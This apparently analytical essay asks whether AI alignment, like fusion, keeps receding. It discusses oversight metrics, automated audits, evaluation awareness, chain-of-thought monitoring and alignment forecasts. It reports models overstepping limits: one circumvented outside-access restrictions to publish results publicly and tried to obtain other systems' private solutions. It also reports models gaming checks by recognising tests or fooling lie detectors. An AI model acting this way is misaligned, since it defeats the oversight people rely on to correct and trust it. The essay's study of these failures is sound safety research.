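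A calculation with invented numbers shows how much detecting failures matters. Suppose ten generations of models separate today's from superintelligence, and alignment has a one-in-ten chance of failing in each. If developers detect and fix nine failures out of ten, the chance of getting through all ten without an undetected failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If they detect and fix half, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they detect none, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Small steps help mainly because developers can check each one before taking the next.

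Hubinger worries most that developers will lose this ability once people can no longer follow what models do, which Leike also warns will happen. Without a correct answer to compare a model's behaviour with, developers can't tell whether a fix has worked. The detection rate in the calculation above would then fall with each generation and be lowest in the last ones, where failure matters most.

At that point, Hubinger argues, developers face the problem of "one-shotting alignment". They need a training process they are confident will produce an aligned model, even though they cannot reliably tell afterwards whether it has. Developers also have only one attempt at this problem, but it arises when people can no longer check a model's work, which might happen well before any system could take over the world. Developers might then unknowingly use a misaligned model to help design its successors.

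Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, may be one way to keep checking for longer. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why it should get harder as models improve. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but it won't clearly be better at keeping itself from thinking about the pretense.

Researchers can also train a model to be misaligned in a known way, then test whether their methods find and fix the fault. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers can experiment on them repeatedly, but the findings still have to carry over to systems with unintended faults.

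For now, neither side can settle how difficult the remaining problem is. Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to manage. But he thinks success with today's models is little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo, because nobody has yet tested current methods on problems of that kind. Garriga-Alonso's experience of smooth progress is limited evidence for the same reason.

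### Whether "solved" is the right word

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether "solving the alignment problem" is a clear way to describe the goal. He compared it to asking whether engineers will solve "the rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the Moon. The engineers need to get that one rocket to the Moon, which doesn't require a general theory that covers every possible rocket.

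This is a good reason not to demand a method for every superintelligence before building one. But the comparison doesn't help a developer decide whether to launch, because nobody knows whether the rocket will arrive until after the flight. A developer who built a superintelligence with no evidence that it was safe could succeed by luck without having been ready.

Shlegeris also suggested that the goal might be to maximise the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes, rather than to align the first human-level AI. On that measure, success comes in degrees. Carlsmith similarly notes that rogue systems might gain control of only part of civilisation.

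*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to the word for a different reason. It compares alignment to raising children, staying married, keeping peace between countries and running an economy, none of which can be solved once and for all. Couples have to keep renegotiating because people change, and central banks keep adjusting their policies without ever abolishing recessions. AI systems, their users and the world around them will change too, so alignment would need continual adjustment. It is also unclear whose wishes an AI system should follow, since those of its users, its developer's shareholders and a democratic majority can conflict.

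One reader of the essay replied that a system generally competent at managing and negotiating all this would itself be a solution. That goal is coherent but very demanding, and it is much closer to Carlsmith's complete or permanent standards than to his definition of solving.

Developers could be ready even if alignment work never ends. An airline never finishes maintaining an aircraft, but on any given morning its engineers can say whether the aircraft is fit to fly. In the same way, a developer could have adequate evidence that a particular system is fit for a particular use, and review that evidence whenever the system or the use changes. The maintenance view does rule out a certificate that stays valid for ever.

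Continual maintenance depends on people being able to repair their mistakes. A couple can make up after a quarrel, and an economy can recover from a recession. The essay acknowledges that its comparisons may understate the difficulty, because parents are smarter and more powerful than their children, while people would be weaker than a superintelligence.

People could also accidentally lose the ability to make repairs. NASA's engineers designed Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, to accept new software by radio. Yudkowsky recounts that in November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have fixed the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

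### Russell's numerical bar

Stuart Russell, a leading professor of AI, has tried to quantify readiness. In December 2025, according to Transformer, he said that safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation, because they would "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer". That would bring the risk down to the level people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors and asteroid strikes.

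A ratio doesn't set a definite standard unless people agree on the starting point. For someone who puts the present risk of catastrophe at 10%, a millionfold improvement would mean reducing it to one in ten million. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand would apparently have to require one in a billion, despite being less worried to begin with. A maximum risk for a particular kind of system over a stated period would be clearer.

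The work would still be worthwhile if it fell short of the bar. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% would prevent nine catastrophes out of ten, although a 1% risk would still be far above what regulators allow for a reactor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Russell's bar is a threshold for permission to build, and progress towards it can be gradual.

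Proving that a system meets the bar would be extremely difficult. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in ten million trials, a tester needs about 30 million independent trials without a single failure. A company might manage that for small coding errors but not for takeovers, because the first failure could be a catastrophe. Results from a confined model would not transfer reliably to an unconfined one. Yudkowsky points out that statistical guarantees lapse when a system is used in conditions that differ from the tests, which is why space engineers don't rely on them.

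An alternative is to combine several weaker safeguards. If each of three safeguards stops 99% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. That matches the low end of the improvement Russell asks for. But safeguards against an intelligent system may all fail for the same reason, for example because the system can detect when people are watching. If all three fail together on just one dangerous action in a thousand, the overall improvement is only about a thousandfold.

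Reactors also show why a sound calculation is not enough. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at least two people had worked out in classified reports how a reactor of that type could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities considered the technical remedy too expensive for such a risk, so they relied on manuals that strictly prohibited operators from letting the reactor approach those conditions. But the control system did not display the value operators needed to follow the rule, and they had to get it from a computer in another building.

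## How progress is measured in fusion and in alignment

The first premise of the comparison with fusion is that alignment has no agreed measure of progress. Fusion has had one since the 1950s, and its predicted dates slipped anyway, so finding one for alignment would not by itself stop the goal from receding. Alignment researchers have recently proposed several measures, but each works only under certain conditions, which may no longer hold as AI becomes more capable.

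### Triple product and energy gain

In 1955 J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, worked out what a useful fusion reactor would have to achieve. Besides being very hot, the fuel must be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to repay the energy spent on heating it. Physicists later combined these quantities into one number:

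triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Confinement time is roughly how long the fuel keeps its heat. A second measure, energy gain, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel.

Wurzel and Hsu compiled both figures for decades of experiments in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) and updated the data in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The best triple product of any tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the fuel in magnetic fields, rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Over the same period, official dates for a working reactor slipped by decades.

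The triple product covers only part of the goal in fusion. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant probably needs a gain of at least 20 if magnets confine the fuel and 100 if lasers compress it. The best tokamak so far has reached 0.63. A plant with enough gain could still be too expensive or unacceptable to the public, and they consider cost and public acceptance as important as gain. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than the tokamak's because they expect those designs to do better on cost and acceptance.

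The tokamak record has now stood for three decades. (Wurzel and Hsu date it to 1996 in their text and to February 1995 in their data table.) Forecast dates for a demonstration plant slipped while the measure was rising rapidly, and eventually stopped slipping during the decades without a new record.

Even as a guide to gain, the triple product can mislead:

| Experiment | Date | Triple product (10²⁰ keV s/m³) | Gain |
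|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR, a US tokamak | February 1995 | 7.9 | 0.16 |
| JET, a European tokamak | October 1997 | 4.7 | 0.63 |
| National Ignition Facility (lasers) | August 2017 | 170 | 0.03 |
| National Ignition Facility (lasers) | August 2021 | 160 | 0.69 |

Laser and magnetic fusion require different triple products, so the figure can only be used to compare machines of the same kind. TFTR set its record with fuel at about 500 million degrees, well above the range in which a higher triple product brings more gain. JET got four times TFTR's gain from a lower triple product at a more suitable temperature.

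The August 2021 experiment at the National Ignition Facility had over twenty times the gain of the 2017 experiment but a slightly lower triple product. It was the first there to ignite, meaning that fusion reactions in the hot centre of the fuel released enough heat to spread the burn outwards. The burning fuel blew itself apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time and so reduced the triple product.

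Physicists therefore measure progress past ignition by gain, the ratio of the fusion energy released to the laser energy that reaches the target. The facility reached a gain of 1.5 in December 2022, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than went into the target, and 4.13 in April 2025. This ratio leaves out how much electricity the lasers use, which a power company would also need to know.

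Fusion physicists knew when to switch measures because theory links each measure to the goal, but alignment has no such theory. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that nobody has a satisfactory account of how models generalise from their training to new situations. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Alignment researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what their measures mean and where they fail.

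### How much a weak supervisor gets out of a strong model

People who supervise superhuman AI will have to train it on work they can't fully judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies a similar problem with existing models. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large, strong one for the superhuman system.

First, the researchers train the weak model on correct answers and record its accuracy. The weak model then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the difference that the strong model makes up despite its weak supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of several later papers to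 use the method, gives the formula, which in words is:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

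Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used supervisors as weak as GPT-2, a model from 2019, to train models as strong as GPT-4. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the supervisor and itself. With the smallest supervisor it recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the training also favored GPT-4's own answers where they differed from the supervisor's labels.

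Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That is the most worrying result because this task is the closest of the three to real alignment training, where developers use such predictions to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

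The results vary by task, so they don't form a single trend that anyone could extend to superhuman models. PGR increased with the size of the strong model on the language questions but decreased on chess. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image tasks, it fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

A constant PGR can also hide a growing shortfall. If the strong model in the example could score 100% instead of 80%, a PGR of 0.75 would bring it to 90%, which is ten points below what it could do instead of five.

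Nobody can calculate PGR for tasks that only a superhuman model can do, because nobody has the correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 learned from text written by people, so it had already seen human-level answers, whereas a future model may have no superhuman examples to learn from. The future model may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's. PGR measures accuracy and does not directly test whether a model would deliberately mislead its supervisor.

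Leike still values PGR because it makes several areas of alignment research measurable. But much of alignment research is work without clear-cut right answers, and Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks of this kind and made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks of this kind for which the team does have answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little to improve.

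### How often weaker AI catches stronger AI

PGR assumes that the strong model cooperates. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model received a rating as overseer and another as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

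chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. When the opponent is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from extra capability than their opponents did. If that continued, oversight in those games would become easier as both sides advanced together. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more.

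Oversight could also work as a chain. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next once people trust it. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Engels and colleagues estimated it for a final system whose general capability is 400 points above that of the first overseer, choosing the best number of links for each game:

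| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so even the best result is barely better than chance. The estimates fall further for even stronger opponents.

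This approach comes closer than PGR to what readiness requires, because it yields a probability of failure that people can compare with other safety standards. US nuclear regulators, for example, want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engels and colleagues also show how risk builds up when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round fails with probability p and a new round comes every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is:

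(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 10% risk per round and one round a year, the chance of getting through every round safely drops to half after 6.6 years. With two rounds a year, this takes 3.3 years. Developers who release new generations faster would therefore have to make each round safer to keep the yearly risk the same.

The estimates apply to games and are not the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. The opponents deceived because the researchers told them to, and a model that escapes in a story might fail to escape in practice. The calculation also treats the links in the chain as independent, although one overseer's mistake could carry over to the next.

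The slope for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it seems because the game partly measured programming skill. More capable opponents did better mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. When the programs did work, the faults in them were no harder to spot than those hidden by weaker models.

### Automated audits and models that recognise them

Companies also need to measure alignment in models they are about to release. Leike's team relies on automated audits, an imperfect metric. One AI system starts from a scenario and probes the model for misconduct, then another judges the transcript. The tested model might be running a shopping assistant for the dark web, or facing a shutdown that it can prevent only by letting people come to harm.

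Deception and cheating in the new models of early 2025 made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo. By his account, audit results then improved strikingly within six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Results on fixed tests and users' impressions were consistent with the audits.

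OpenAI also reports progress in 2026. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra, released that September, "significantly better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he gives no figures.

Scores could also improve because models have learned to recognise audits. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of audit scenarios, the audit finds misconduct in 2% of them. If its successor otherwise behaves the same but recognises 90%, the audit finds misconduct in 1%. Measured misconduct has halved, but both models still misbehave in 10% of real situations.

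Fusion researchers don't have this problem, since a plasma can't tell that anyone is measuring it.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much of its progress came from models' awareness of being tested by examining the models' internals. While developing Opus 4.5, it found and removed a set of training data that was causing a lot of this awareness. The finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness had some effect, but a fairly minor one compared with the real improvement. He adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

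This is meaningful evidence, because if awareness had been hiding most of the misconduct, removing its source should have made the audit results worse, as in the invented example. But Anthropic was also making other changes to improve the model's alignment, and these could have outweighed any newly exposed misconduct. The estimate also depends on whether Anthropic's methods for looking inside a model can reliably detect awareness.

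An audit covers only the kinds of situations someone thought to include. Developers also use the results to decide what to fix, so a model may improve more on the audited scenarios than elsewhere. People can still read the transcripts and notice when a good score looks undeserved. Once they no longer can, improving alignment would feel, in Leike's words, like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

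### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in words before they act. Developers can check these words, called the chain of thought, as well as the model's behaviour. Developers reward or penalise the result but try not to train the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad intention out of it. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users so that it could avoid training that reasoning.

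According to Pachocki, OpenAI has mainly counted on this kind of monitoring to check whether its alignment methods work in new situations. He argues that being able to check is currently even more important than the methods themselves. But OpenAI's evaluations indicate that its ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", and he gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without putting their reasoning into words.

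Together with his claim about Astra's alignment, this means OpenAI's models may be getting better aligned and harder to check at the same time. Readiness requires adequate evidence, so it could decline even while the models improve. A developer might reasonably trust a slightly less aligned model with a particular job if the developer could see its reasoning.

Pachocki doesn't consider the decline irreversible. OpenAI is studying how different training pressures affect the reasoning, and it is working on monitors that also have access to a model's internal activity. He expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. If developers hold back models they can't monitor, losing this measure would slow progress in capabilities too.

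### Whether safety scores only reflect capability

A model may also do better on safety tests simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far this explained scores at the time. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each of various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

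Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Two tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench (a set of 80 conversation questions) and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so MT-Bench was about as good a test of general capability as the tests designed for that purpose. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

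It is easy to confuse measures of alignment with measures of general capability. Chatbot Arena, which they treat as an alignment benchmark, is also the website Engels and colleagues used to measure general capability.

Even when the correlation is high, an improvement can help users, since a more capable model may misunderstand its instructions less often. But the score can't show whether alignment research contributed to the improvement, or whether alignment is keeping up. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

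The results from 2024 may not hold for newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared capability with misalignment in 40 models. The absolute value of the correlation was 0.45 among the original 21 models and 0.07 among the 19 added in July 2026. With so few models, a difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

Differences between models of similar capability are more convincing. Three models that scored about 0.8 on capability had safety scores of 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok-4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3). Capability can't explain a spread that wide, so these tests measure something besides capability. They may still fail to predict how a model will behave in use.

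### Failures that the evaluations missed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access in 2026, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access while it worked on the problem.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's chat system, but it was working on a public benchmark whose rules told participants to publish them on a public website. It got around the restrictions on outside access and published them there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task because they were less persistent and found no way around the restrictions. A test would have recorded that they stayed within their limits, but they did so for lack of ability, and good behaviour of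 that kind disappears as capability rises.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. Safeguards that approve or block single actions were a poor defence, because an unacceptable sequence could consist of steps that each looked acceptable.

A measure based on single actions can also improve while the risk per task rises. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step. Over a task of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the next model has half the risk per step but is given tasks four times as long, the chance per task rises to 86%.

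OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task. When it replayed a small set of cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It also found that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. A measure needs this kind of evidence, but OpenAI published no figures for it and could build the tests only after seeing the failures.

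The break-in at Hugging Face became known in the same month. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents respected the boundary against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. An evaluation that tested only for manipulation could have missed these other actions and given the agents a good score.

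Pachocki also mentions recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model, which he thinks probably involved a different weakness. When developers train a generally well-intentioned model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to adjust its good intentions to fit the goal. That would be a serious problem for anyone who monitors reasoning, because the chain of thought might contain only good motives.

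These incidents show that a developer could have good and improving scores and still be surprised by what its models did. They don't prove that the improvement in audits was an illusion. Newer models get longer tasks and more freedom, so they can cause more serious failures even if they misbehave less often in any given situation. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a few incidents without also counting the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

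### What a valid measure would have to predict

Before a large fusion experiment runs, physicists publish the triple product they expect from it. The projection for ITER is about nine times the tokamak record. ITER's schedule has slipped again, to 2039 in Wurzel and Hsu's data, but anyone will be able to check the prediction once it runs.

A valid measure of alignment would have to support the same kind of prediction. Before releasing a model, its developer would predict how often the model would do something unauthorised in real use. Suppose the developer predicts three such cases per 100,000 tasks, then gives the model to a limited group of users and finds thirty per 100,000. The audits behind the forecast understated the risk tenfold, and the developer has good reason to distrust their next result. If the forecasts for several successive models are roughly right, the developer has some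 grounds for relying on the next one.

These forecasts would have to cover whole tasks, as long as those people assign in practice. They would also have to hold for models more capable than any the researchers used to develop the measure, because the decision is always about the next model. And they should not depend on whether a model recognises a test. Developers could check this by making a model more or less aware that it is being tested and seeing whether the forecast changes. They could also give the model easier opportunities to misbehave, to find out whether it had been holding back or was unable to misbehave.

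Counting failures during limited use won't work for the worst ones, so developers would need to find milder failures that reliably become more common before severe ones occur. The incidents of 2026 might help researchers look for such warning signs, provided companies report near misses as well as the cases that make the news.

Even a measure that passed all these tests would need a target. Lawson could calculate how well a reactor had to perform because he knew how much energy it would lose. Nobody has made a similar calculation for an audit score or a PGR, so researchers can't yet use even a steady rise in either to predict when alignment methods will be ready.

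## The dates and odds that researchers have given

The comparison with fusion also depends on insiders giving dates that turn out to be too early. Fusion officials published dated targets for decades, so anyone can check them against what happened. Alignment researchers have seldom named a year. The clearest exception is the four-year goal that OpenAI set in July 2023, and its deadline is about nine months away. Most other public estimates are odds, and they vary widely.

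### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) defined the Superalignment team's goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". The company focused on superintelligence rather than human-level AI because it was unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case. It also required any solution to come with evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

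In his interview with AXRP, Leike described the kind of system he had in mind. It would be vastly smarter than people, might think much faster, and could run as many copies working together. His team had to find out how to align such a system with a given set of human values, and he treated the choice of those values as a separate question. When the interviewer asked what being on schedule would look like, Leike worked backwards from the deadline:

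| By | What the team wanted to have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Techniques it would trust to align an automated alignment researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering |
| Mid-2026 | The automated alignment researcher, mostly finished |
| Mid-2027 | The core problems of aligning superintelligence solved with that system's help |

The deadline was only partly a forecast of how long the research would take. Leike said the team wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. The last criterion depends on when the world might need a solution.

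He also made the schedule depend on AI capability. GPT-4 had not been smart enough to help much with alignment research. If later models couldn't help much either, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the team would have less than four years and need to change its plan. A deadline set this way can move earlier even when nobody has learned anything about alignment.

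OpenAI said it was not guaranteed to succeed. Leike accepted that if the team missed the goal, it would have to tell the public and then ask whether the world could get more time or whether the whole approach had been wrong.

### The computing power that never came

Like ERDA's fusion planners in 1976, OpenAI specified resources along with its date. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got anything close to that. OpenAI reviewed the team's budget every quarter and kept it far below the promised level, and senior managers routinely refused requests for extra chips between reviews.

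Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. But when Leike resigned, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

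The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request in the first year without breaking the promise.

The amount of computing power was also fixed, at 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, that amount would be 2.5% of its total three years later.

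Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. The team had lasted a little over ten months of the planned 48. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded by describing OpenAI's approach to safety. By Kahn's account, they emphasized testing models in development much more than working out in theory how to make future ones safe.

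### Missing inputs or a harder problem

If missing inputs are the only cause of a delay, the work that does get funded should go roughly to plan. The Superalignment team's funded work had mixed results. In its best-known research, which Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, weak models supervised strong ones fairly well on language questions but badly on the task closest to real alignment training. More chips might have helped, but the weak result seems at least partly due to the difficulty of the problem. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, so nobody knows how those would have turned out.

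Work elsewhere is better evidence of difficulty. Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the same problem. By his 2023 schedule, the techniques for aligning an automated researcher should have been in hand by mid-2025. His new team spent much of that year on hard tasks without clear-cut right answers and made little progress. In January 2026 he thought a trustworthy automated alignment researcher was in sight, but he didn't claim to have one. (OpenAI's current target of March 2028 is for an automated AI researcher in general, so it isn't a revised date for the same goal.)

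The shortage of chips helps explain why, by May 2024, this team had achieved less than it planned, and the difficulty of the problem helps explain why nobody else has reached the goal since. Dividing the delay between these two causes would require knowing what fraction of the promised computing power the team received, and nobody has published that figure. Even that figure would cover only the first ten months. A programme that has stopped makes no progress however easy the problem is, so its slip rate is 1.

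The case also differs from fusion in who withheld the resources. ERDA's planners made the fusion forecasts, but Congress set the budget. OpenAI both announced the date and controlled the chips. An AI company that gives a date for solving alignment is partly predicting its own future budgets, and the people doing the research may have little say in those.

The goal remains unmet. In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still listed adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to trick it, among the problems researchers had not fully solved. This problem affects today's models, which are well short of superintelligence.

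### What forecasters expected

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. For the answer to be yes, OpenAI must announce success by 30 June 2027. The combined forecast was 1% in September 2025, from 215 people, and still 1% in June 2026, from 218.

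A company can claim success without convincing anyone, so announcing a solution should be easier than finding one. The forecasters apparently didn't expect even an announcement. But OpenAI had little reason to announce that it had completed a project whose team it had disbanded, so the 1% estimate may reflect the company's priorities as much as the difficulty of the problem.

Forecasts gave alignment in general low odds even before OpenAI set its goal. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, reported a 10% chance that researchers would solve the "control problem" before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI in check, such as restricting what it can do.

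Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* is the same question about "weak" AGI, a less demanding milestone. The median forecast was 1% in both December 2024 and November 2025. The mean was 4.5%, so a minority of the 212 forecasters were much more hopeful than the rest.

Most of the drop from 10% to 1% could reflect a shorter expected wait rather than a change in how hard people think alignment is. In April 2022, forecasters expected the first AGI in 2037, about 15 years away. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected the first weakly general AI in April 2028, three and a half years away. If the chance of solving the control problem were 0.7% every year, there would be a 10% chance of solving it within 15 years but only a 2.4% chance within three and a half.

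A small group in London was much more hopeful in 2022. Fourteen people met that summer to discuss the future of AI safety, and they drew their expected dates for AGI on a whiteboard. Very few of them had ever worked out a date for when someone would solve alignment, and those few settled on 15 years, or 2037.

The organisers then used this date to estimate the chance that alignment would come first. They treated 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, compared it with the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI, and got 59%. They presented the curve as an illustration, and it isn't reliable enough for much else, since it implies about a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before 2022. The gap between 59% and the 10% on Metaculus that spring shows that both estimates have little evidence behind them.

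Collecting more estimates doesn't necessarily help. The same organisers averaged 24 safety researchers' estimates of the chance that AGI leads to disaster and got 29%. Two of the researchers objected that the figures attributed to them were for narrower questions, such as what would happen if developers used one particular training method. One of them said his figure for a broader question might be about 10% rather than 30%. Takeda and colleagues had a similar problem when they counted quotations of the fusion joke as forecasts.

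One forecast has been rising and falling instead of staying near zero. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks how many of those experts will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. Metaculus opened it in January 2025, and the median forecast moved as follows:

| Date | Forecasters | Expected share of experts who will say "sufficient" |
|---|---|---|
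| January 2025 | 14 | 23.6% |
| March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% |
| July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% |
| June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% |

A forecast of 20% here means that the forecasters expect one expert in five to be satisfied, not that they see a 20% chance that the problem is solved. They were also very unsure. In July 2025, the middle half of their combined estimate ran from 16% to 52%.

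The rise during 2025 fits the better audit results that Leike reported for that year's models. The fall is harder to explain. It had happened by June 2026, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July can't have caused it. Fewer than forty people took part, so a handful of them can move the median a long way, and neither change is strong evidence about the state of the field.

### Researchers who changed their minds

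Some specialists have become far less worried. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. He found current models better aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

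Taking the middle of each range, Dalrymple's odds of extinction fell about twelvefold, from about 9 to 11 down to about 1 to 14. New evidence would justify that drop only if it were about twelve times as likely in a world where AI turns out well as in one where it kills everyone. If Hubinger is right that researchers haven't yet met the hard parts of alignment, today's models would look much the same in both worlds, so their good behaviour couldn't justify such a large change. If the hard parts turn out not to exist, Dalrymple moved his estimate in the right direction.

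His new estimate is also not a prediction of when anyone will solve alignment. He assumed that alignment research would make no further progress. People can become less afraid because they think failure is less likely to be fatal, even if they don't expect success any sooner.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job in December 2025, explains why he is confident. He thinks much apparent misconduct comes from models guessing what people want. In one well-known test, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after its manager pressured it to perform. But when its instructions strongly discouraged such trades, it almost never made them.

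He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built detectors that look for lies in a model's internal activity and then trained the model against them. This training cut the rate of lying from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detectors to stop the model from learning to fool them.

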